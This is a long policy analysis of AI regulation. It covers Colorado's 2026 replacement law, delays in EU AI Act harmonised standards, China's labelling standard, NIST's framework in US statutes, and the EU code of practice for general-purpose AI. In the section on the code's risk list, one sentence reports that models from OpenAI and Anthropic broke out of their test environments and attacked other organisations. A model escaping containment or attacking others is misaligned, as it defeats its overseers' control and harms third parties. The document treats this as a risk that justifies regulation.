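Polis complained about the act's complexity on the day he signed it, and four months before the executive order the state delayed it for the first time. The working group proposed a replacement before the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not produce the idea of a narrower law. Colorado was still under outside pressure, since industry had objected throughout and the White House had published a plan critical of state AI rules in July 2025. The lawsuit probably affected bargaining most, because once the attorney general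 had agreed not to enforce the old act, its supporters could no longer threaten to let it take effect.

Nobody ever had to write an impact assessment under Colorado's 2024 act, so the claims that its paperwork would have been unbearable and that it would have reduced discrimination are both untested predictions. The vagueness of "reasonable care" was a drafting problem, but the attorney general could have fixed much of it through rules. New York City's law took effect and stayed in force, so there is evidence of the faults in its wording and staffing.

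### The 2026 replacement, line by line

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with a duty of disclosure. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI that is a "substantial factor", meaning that it assists in a decision and could alter the outcome | Software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome ("materially influence") |
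| Decisions covered | Those with a material legal or similarly significant effect | Those that relate to access, selection or pay in the listed areas, with many exceptions |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Internal work | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Neither, but companies must keep records for three years |
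| Notice beforehand | Whenever people deal with an AI system, unless it is obvious | When software will influence a covered decision |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the type and source of the data | The decision and the software's role within 30 days, with more on request |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Compulsory on explanations and consumer rights, optional on the rest |

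The change from "substantial factor" to "materially influence" makes the inspector's job harder. Under the old definition, it was enough that a score could have altered the outcome, which an inspector could often judge from how the company had set up its software. Under the new one, the score must have affected the outcome. If a recruiter sees a low score, rejects the applicant, and says she would have rejected him anyway, the state now has to show that the score made a difference. The act helps a little by listing ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can affect a decision.

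The drafters learned from some earlier mistakes, such as other states' broad definitions of "algorithm". The act expressly excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for covered decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The exclusion probably does not apply when a manager pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, because she intends to use it for a covered decision. The law would then apply to her employer even though the chatbot's maker had done nothing wrong.

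Under the law, for example, a landlord who rejects a tenant partly because of a screening score must tell the tenant within 30 days what part the software played. On request, the landlord must also name the software, its version and its developer, and list the types and sources of personal data, as far as the developer has supplied that information. If the data include someone else's eviction, the tenant can have the record corrected, but not the score itself. The tenant can also ask a person to reconsider the decision, though the landlord has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

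He also can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Before suing a company, the attorney general must normally, until 2030, give it 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Someone who believes that a tool discriminated against him can still sue under the state's ordinary discrimination laws, and the act divides liability in those cases between developer and deployer according to fault. The act also voids contract terms that protect either company from the cost of its own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a software vendor can't require its customers to cover that cost.

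The act largely exempts hospitals and insurers, except in their hiring, and often lets banks rely on notices that federal credit law already requires. These exceptions save companies from sending two letters about one decision, but healthcare and insurance were among the main areas the legislature set out to cover.

### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 act delegates much better than its predecessor. It requires the attorney general to write rules on explanations and on consumers' rights by 1 January 2027, and lets him clarify "materially influence" through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". A presumption would deal with a recruiter's claim that the score had not mattered, because the employer would have to show that this was true. Explicit grants of authority like this one make federal rules easier to defend after *Loper Bright*, although Colorado's courts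 follow their own rules on deference.

The attorney general's office published a first draft on 11 August 2026. The draft proposed both a low and a high threshold for when a factor is more than trivial (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news article). Asking for comments on two concrete versions is a sensible way to get useful answers from companies, which otherwise tend to say that any threshold is too low. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the public hearing took place on 26 October.

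Business groups wanted more time and a narrower rule. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the October draft had fixed several earlier problems, but he asked that duties under the rules start no sooner than twelve months after the final text. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw pointed out that this offer is not binding and does not define those words. He also objected that the office had not estimated the cost to businesses and that its presumption of material influence went beyond the statute. Technology and banking groups also raised conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

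The complaint about time is fair. The legislature made the rules due on the same day the duties start, so the attorney general could meet the deadline and still leave companies no time to read the final text. The complaint about the presumption is weaker because the statute explicitly mentions presumptions, though the office could still write one that is too broad.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for stronger rules, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. These groups have good reason to care about the details, since a company could use a loose definition of a phrase such as "commercially reasonable" to refuse most requests for human review.

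The attorney general does not appear to have issued final rules by early December. The law firm Davis Polk says the start date depends on the final rules, but the act's section on effective dates contains no such condition. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan also treated 1 January as the start date. Companies may therefore have to give people explanations before the state has settled what those explanations must contain.

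### Colorado and the five tests

The new act does well on duty and revision because an inspector can check compliance by applying for a flat, waiting for a refusal and counting 30 days, and the attorney general can rewrite the rules without a new statute. Its scope depends heavily on the final presumption. If that is strong, companies will know that a score shown to the decision-maker generally brings them under the act. A weak one could leave each company to decide for itself how much its software matters, as happened in New York.

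Enforcement is the weakest part of Colorado's law. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. That is about two working days a week to help write the rules, answer questions and police decisions about jobs, homes, loans and schools across the state. The office's other consumer-protection staff have other laws to enforce, and New York's experience suggests that general staff may miss faults in technical documents even when they have the documents.

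It is not yet certain whether the act will pass the fifth test. The April court order also covered any replacement passed in the same session, and gave xAI 28 days after the replacement's enactment to file a new request to block enforcement. If the act survives, the attorney general must report each January, starting in 2028, how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation. New York City's law has no such requirement, and it took a state audit to find out how little the city was doing to enforce it.

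## Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The EU left most of the detail on high-risk AI systems to private organisations, whereas Colorado's legislature left the details of its law to an attorney general whose office gained 0.4 of a post. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, or as safety parts of regulated products. The private organisations write harmonised standards, which the Commission requests, reviews and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the matching legal requirement unless they can show that it doesn't.

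The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. By late October 2026, it had cited one in the Official Journal. Parliament and the Council had meanwhile postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the other standards were not ready.

### The division of labour since 1985

European governments used to negotiate technical details in the laws themselves, which could take years for a single type of product. Since the "New Approach" of 1985, EU product laws have mostly contained "essential requirements", and standards bodies have supplied the technical details. For example, the law on toys requires parts to be too large for children under three to swallow or inhale. The matching standard describes a cylinder slightly more than three centimetres wide, and a part that fits entirely inside it is too small. An inspector can do this test in seconds.

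Three private organisations write these standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical goods) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, and much of the knowledge comes from engineers whose employers make the products. Legislators therefore need far less technical knowledge than if they wrote the tests themselves, but they still need to write requirements that somebody can turn into a test.

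Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that meets the law in another way has to prove that it did, and it may lose the right to assess its own product. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, some manufacturers can avoid an outside assessor only if they have applied standards covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Makers of radio equipment have already faced this problem. According to adamleonsmith, a blogger who follows the work on AI standards, nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments of cybersecurity until the standards arrived in 2025.

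### How quality management became a standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to run a quality management system. The provider needs written procedures for testing the product, managing its data and reporting serious incidents, and a record of which managers are responsible. The Act doesn't specify what a good procedure contains, so that was left to a standard, EN 18286, which took 41 months to produce.

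| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, updated June 2025 |
| Drafting | Joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | Commission | In effect 14 October 2026 |

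The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and specified which articles of the Act the standards should cover. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. One of its working groups drafted EN 18286 under a chair from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials had registered as observers on the committee. They attend meetings and explain the Act, but they don't draft or vote.

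Public enquiry is the main chance for outsiders to influence a standard. The enquiry on prEN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, opened seven weeks later than planned (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*). The national standards bodies then voted on the draft. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates of the standard's adoption and of the Commission decision that brought it into effect.

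EN 18286 applies to AI providers in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). When the Commission cites a standard, an annex matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. An inspector visiting a maker of hiring software can therefore start with the duty to report incidents, find the matching clause, and ask for the procedure and records it requires.

The legal effect of EN 18286, the quality management standard, is not entirely clear. The European Commission's 2025 request for standards describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the quality management requirements are in Article 17. The 2026 amendments assume that standards can create a presumption for both groups of articles, so regulators will probably treat EN 18286 as having full effect, though a lawyer could contest this in a dispute.

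EN 18286 is also limited because it covers quality management systems, which govern how a company works. A provider could follow every clause and still sell software that ranks applicants badly. The standards for the software itself, on accuracy, data and robustness, weren't ready when EN 18286 took effect.

### The Commission's review of the drafts

In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its research service read all the draft standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and how the committee had divided the subject between them. These were serious faults to find that late, but the review caught them before the final text. For other laws, the Commission had often relied on outside consultants, and standards had regularly reached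 the end of the process before anyone discovered that they didn't meet the conditions for citation.

The officials used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had already agreed for those consultants. Among other things, it requires that:

- the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices;
- tests are reproducible, so that a company can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way;
- requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

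A clause that required a system to be "sufficiently accurate" would fail the first two items on the checklist. A clause could pass if it named the data, the formula for the error rate and the number of test runs, and required the result to be no worse than the figure in the product's instructions. The checklist is close to the test for a checkable duty used throughout these cases, and it is applied before the rule takes effect. Few legislatures check their own bills in a similar way.

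The last criterion fits quality management badly, because a quality management system is a feature of the company. The Act requires providers to have one, so the Commission had little basis to object. Still, the only standard to have passed covers the subject furthest from what the checklist was meant to produce.

The committee could have saved years on Article 17 by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on AI management systems. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it defines risk differently and has a different overall objective. ISO's rules for management systems define risk as uncertainty that could affect the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. If a bank's software wrongly rejected 300 loan applicants a year and none of them ever found out why, the bank might reasonably record this as a minor risk to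 itself, but the applicants could lose their homes. Colorado's 2024 act had accepted the same ISO standard as a basis for a company's risk-management programme, so a company could have met Colorado's requirement by following a standard that the Commission considered unsuitable for the AI Act.

### Why fairness is harder to standardise than cement

Cement is a typical subject for a European standard. To test its strength, a laboratory mixes it with fixed amounts of water and standard sand, casts small bars and crushes them after 28 days. Cement of class 42.5 must withstand at least 42.5 megapascals. Nobody disputes what strength means, and two laboratories in different countries should get nearly the same result.

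Fairness has no agreed meaning. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes selects exactly those 100 people. Its impact ratio, the measure New York City uses, is 40/60 = 0.67, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The tool could instead select 50 of each, but it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. A laboratory can calculate these numbers, but the calculation can't determine whether the law should prefer equal selection rates or equal treatment of qualified people.

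The example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. In practice the records usually show whom managers hired or promoted in the past, and those decisions may have been unfair. To write a real test, a standards committee would have to choose a formula and a minimum for hiring, lending, policing and schools, and so settle political questions that Parliament and the Council left open.

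Human oversight is also difficult because it depends on people as well as the product. The Act requires a way for people to stop a system, and a stop button is easy to test. It's much harder to test whether the person in front of it will notice a mistake. In a hypothetical experiment, reviewers might check 200 job applications, including 20 that the software has scored wrongly. They might catch 14 of the errors with five minutes for each file and four with 30 seconds. The software would be the same, but the employer decides how long reviewers get, and the employer isn't the company that has to meet the standard.

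A standard can still require useful features, such as a screen that shows the reasons for a score, a warning when an applicant's data look unlike the training data, and a log of every decision a reviewer changed. None of them guarantees oversight, but an inspector can check them all.

Standards bodies usually write down what good firms already do, but the AI Act asked them for standards in areas with no established state of the art, as adamleonsmith points out. He also attributes the delay to the committee's size and diversity, which slowed agreement, and to the standards bodies' limited resources. He sees similar trouble outside AI, in standards for medical devices, machinery and radio equipment, and the revision of the main cement standard has been under way for over a decade. So a measurable subject helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a quick standard.

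### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline in the Commission's first request. In June the Commission issued a new request with an August 2025 deadline, which they also missed. The second deadline can't have been very realistic, since it gave the committee about two more months to repair drafts that officials had just found faulty in scope and structure.

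In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them only for final comments. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

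If a draft standard skips the vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A disability organisation might point out, for example, that a test for interview software leaves out people who stammer, and the committee could fully agree but still publish the test unchanged. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that any stakeholder could comment during the enquiry, and presented this as one of the safeguards for fundamental rights. That safeguard is much weaker if the committee doesn't address the comments until the next version.

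EN 18286 doesn't seem to have skipped the formal vote, since a later catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, shows that stage as completed. Its enquiry opened just under a year before the Commission's citation took effect. At that pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by about mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, and companies would then have no time to apply it. Skipping the vote could save some months, but the later dates still leave much less time than they appear to.

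### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Parliament and the Council postponed the duties through the AI Omnibus, officially the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council of the EU dates its own decision, which completed the adoption, to 29 June. The timeline from European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date, which can't be right because it precedes Parliament's vote. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

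Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council cited the late standards, the lack of alternative guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the new dates. The delays in setting up authorities deserve more attention, because even with a full set of standards in August 2026, some countries would have had nobody to enforce them.

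In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as final limits. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, reports that Parliament and the Council chose a fixed timeline instead. The Commission's version would have spared companies duties without standards, but it would also have made the starting date of a law depend on a private committee, some of whose members work for companies that would benefit from delay. With fixed dates, a late standard is mainly a problem for the companies that need it, which gives them a reason to help finish it.

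Delay also permanently reduces what the Act covers. A provider that sells the first copy of a product before the starting date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment program that reaches the market in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but the rule also gives companies a reason not to improve flawed products.

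The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, weakened the duty to train staff in using AI, and moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach, so that the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. It requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a company satisfy the AI Act and existing product laws together. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the trade union confederation ETUC had expected the package to have little effect on JTC 21's work, but the extra request could well go to that committee.

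Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. She blames overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She is right that the technical requirements on data, accuracy and oversight stayed almost the same. Whether more time helps depends on why the standards are late. Another 16 months may be enough if the committee was slow to agree, but if nobody knows how to write a reproducible test for some of the requirements, the same drafts could still be stalled in 2027. EN 18286 is only weak evidence for the more optimistic view, because it covers written procedures, which were always going to be the easiest part.

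### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't adequately protect fundamental rights. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

After two missed deadlines, the Commission had a good case for adopting common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any "at this stage" and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports a plan for non-binding guidelines, which would help companies understand the Act but wouldn't give them a presumption of conformity.

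The Commission's reluctance to write common specifications is understandable. The officials who reviewed the draft standards could recognise a test that wasn't reproducible, but inventing a good one is harder and takes people who have built and tested such systems. Companies also dislike common specifications because they have less influence over them. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), explains that copyright restrictions have kept international standards from reaching the Commission. Leaving those standards out of its specifications would move European rules away from global practice, while reproducing them without paying would invite legal disputes.

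The threat of common specifications might still have been useful, because standards bodies have a reason to hurry if they expect the Commission to take over subjects where their work is late. The Commission largely gave up that leverage in 2025 by announcing that it had no plans to adopt common specifications.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates bad administration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public can't see who its members work for. It wanted the Commission to make sure that:

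- the experts' employers are public;
- consultants disclose their interests and the clients they represent;
- minutes and working documents are public;
- groups representing society have a more balanced share of the seats.

The group's legal case relied on two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a dispute over stone that had damaged an Irish building, the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024, it held that the public has an overriding interest in reading these standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The group argued that if a standard is law, the process of writing it must also be open.

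The Commission accepted its duty to monitor but not the conclusion about openness. A standard has legal effects only after the Commission cites it, so in its view the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It had no information on the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under the code of conduct, members who use what they learned in meetings must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

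The legal distinction between a draft and a cited standard is sound. In practice, however, important choices, such as which formula defines bias, are made several years before the standard becomes law, and outsiders cannot tell from the text who argued for them.

The Commission defended the balance of JTC 21 by pointing to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This doesn't settle the argument, because respondents classified themselves and "independent" may include consultants with large companies as clients, which is why campaigners want the clients' names. Headcounts also don't show how much time each person can spend on the work. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year in total to the four officially recognised organisations for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, which have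 to cover every kind of standard. The environmental organisation mostly just monitors the AI work.

The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. It took part in developing EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A public-interest group can therefore take part if it has the staff. ANEC's influence on the text is harder to trace because the working documents are private.

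The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs people who understand the technology and that companies are the main users of the standards. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups because those require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against publishing employers' names, which excludes nobody. The US Office of Technology Assessment printed its advisers' names and affiliations, and people from the industries it was studying still agreed to advise it.

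Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026, 14 months after opening it and six weeks after the first standard took effect. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. She also stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that shapes how EU law works in practice, and suggested ways for the Commission to get the standards bodies to be more open. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, which can't simply give orders to the standards bodies because they are private organisations.

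The decision probably describes the formal safeguards fairly, and the February 2025 review did send drafts back. But elected politicians have less control over standards than over delegated acts. Parliament or a national government can object to a standard after the Commission cites it, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. With a delegated act, Parliament or the Council can block the text outright. It is strange that the more political details of rules on who gets a job or a loan go through the procedure with the weaker veto.

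### China's binding labelling standard

In March 2025, China published a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content, together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets out how to label it. Both took effect on 1 September that year. The visible label on a picture must include "AI" or the Chinese equivalent, in letters at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side. A video must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Providers must also add metadata to the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company that produced it.

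A company could read its duty and the technical detail on the same day and had nearly six months to prepare, whereas the Commission's guidelines on marking left European companies 13 days. To check compliance, an inspector needs a ruler and a program that reads metadata.

Part of the difference comes from the subject, since label size, like cement, is easier to standardise than fairness. China's example doesn't show that its agencies could write a good compulsory standard for bias in hiring. Its method also gives companies only one way to comply. A European provider that invents a better mark than the one in a harmonised standard can use it and argue that it complies, while in China it would still have to add the prescribed label. Metadata is also easy to remove, so even a clear and checkable duty may do little to stop someone who wants to deceive.

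### NIST's framework in American statutes

The United States has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for AI, but some states have used a federal document for a similar purpose. Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement science, to write a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023. The framework groups good practice under four headings, called govern, map, measure and manage.

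Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk-management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and the policy must take NIST's framework or another recognised standard into account. Colorado's repealed act listed NIST's framework alongside the ISO standard that the Commission had rejected.

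A legislature can draw on the work of hundreds of specialists by referring to the NIST framework in a single sentence. But NIST wrote the framework as advice, and deliberately left organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate and to document the decision. Two companies could both follow it closely while one accepts an error rate of 1% and the other 20%. As with EN 18286, an inspector can check whether the documents exist, but not whether the product is good enough. Lawyers can also dispute what "substantially complies" means.

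The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a federal agency can update the details without a new state statute. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. A state that ties its law to the latest version delegates part of that law to an administration that opposes much state regulation of AI. The state could name a fixed edition instead, but its legislature would then have to notice when that edition became outdated.

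## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's harmonised standards cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, companies can instead follow a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code in under a year, and most of the leading Western developers signed it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the legal duties behind the code.

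### Why the Act uses a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The text setting out the new duties is brief. Every provider must document its model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

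No standards existed for general-purpose models, and the duties would start on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Writing standards the usual way would have been far too slow, since the first standard for high-risk systems took 41 months. The Act therefore required the Commission's AI Office to get a code written by May 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

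### How the experts drafted it

Around 1,000 companies, campaign groups, academics and other participants signed up to comment. The Commission split the work among four groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce that risk, and company governance. It appointed independent experts to lead the groups and draft the code. The title page of the safety chapter names nine of these experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

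The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected written comments and held meetings after each one. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also mentions separate workshops for model providers. The practical reason for these was that only the providers could say whether a proposed test would take a day or a month, but they also had the most at stake in the answer.

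The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began. It has three chapters:

- Transparency, with a form on which providers document their models.
- Copyright, which includes respecting website owners' machine-readable refusals to let companies train on their content.
- Safety and security, with ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The experts wrote it on the assumption that only five to 15 companies would fall into this group.

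### What changed between the first draft and the last

Each draft was public, so anyone can see what the experts changed. One of the most disputed points was the list of systemic risks that every provider must assess.

| First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Kept |
| Cyber offence | Kept, and limited to large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
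| Loss of control of powerful autonomous models | Kept, with a longer definition |
| Automated AI research | Folded into loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and loss of trust in the media | Narrowed to manipulation that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Dropped from the compulsory list |

The digital rights group CDT (2024) had objected that the first list favoured catastrophic risks. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of biological or cyber attacks, and it thought "loss of control" and "loss of trust in media" were too vague. The experts tightened both definitions but kept all the catastrophic risks and dropped discrimination, the item closest to a rights group's concerns. About a year and a half after CDT's submission, models from OpenAI and Anthropic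 broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, so the decision to keep cyber offence and loss of control looks right.

The decision to remove discrimination from the list of risks is harder to judge. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small model can discriminate too, so the experts had a legal reason to drop it. Model providers also wanted a shorter list. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission in March 2025 that such risks were never meant to be optional. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) describes a debate full of conflicting interests and growing political pressure, and the published drafts don't show why the experts removed discrimination. Under the final text, a provider must still consider discrimination when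 it looks for further risks, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

### Who signed, and what signing does

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is longer and more demanding than the other two, and objected in particular to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The big Chinese developers were not on the list either.

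Meta still has to obey the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission by some other means that it complies, and it can't know in advance which means the Commission will accept. Lawyers at William Fry made a similar complaint, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, expect signatories to get potentially fewer audits and easier requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

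Signing the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide. Following the code gives a provider good evidence of compliance but doesn't shift the burden of proof to the authorities. The Commission assessed the code as adequate in August 2025, so fining a company that had followed every measure would look inconsistent.

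### Commitment 8, from the statute to the evidence

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" but does not specify who in the company should do this. The only hint is in the preamble, which gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of good risk management. An inspector relying only on the statute could hardly object to a company where nobody in particular was responsible for safety.

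The experts turned that hint into Commitment 8. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires a signatory to define four responsibilities and assign them across the company, from the board down to operational teams. The code then describes one arrangement that it treats as sufficient. The last column below, which is not part of the code, gives examples of documents an inspector could ask for.

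| Responsibility | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | The committee's mandate and minutes |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Job descriptions and sign-offs on releases |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Organisation chart, risk assessments |
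| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | Audit reports to the board |

Banks use a similar division, in which one group takes risks, another monitors them and a third audits both. Small companies can use a simpler version.

A signatory also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power (Measure 8.2) and promote a "healthy risk culture" (Measure 8.3). The code's examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities.

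The provider must describe the division of responsibilities in its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, and notify the AI Office of that framework. It must also record its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has a section on responsibilities that follows the three measures.

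A company's framework might say that its chief scientist both runs research and monitors risk. This departs from the model arrangement, in which the monitor must not run research. But it doesn't necessarily break the commitment, because the company may argue that its own arrangement is "appropriate", which the code defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The inspector then has to decide whether the arrangement meets that definition.

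The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the measures much as a court would interpret a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist. The checklist should make inspections much more consistent, but it arrived 15 months after the code and nearly three months after enforcement began.

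Commitment 8 has the same limit as the standard on quality management. A company could have a clear organisation chart and still release a dangerous model. Evidence of who was responsible for what would be most useful after something goes wrong. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the AI Office could ask who approved turning off the models' filters, and whether anyone outside the research team had the authority to refuse.

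### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone until its powers started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. A regulation on procedure came into force eight days later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

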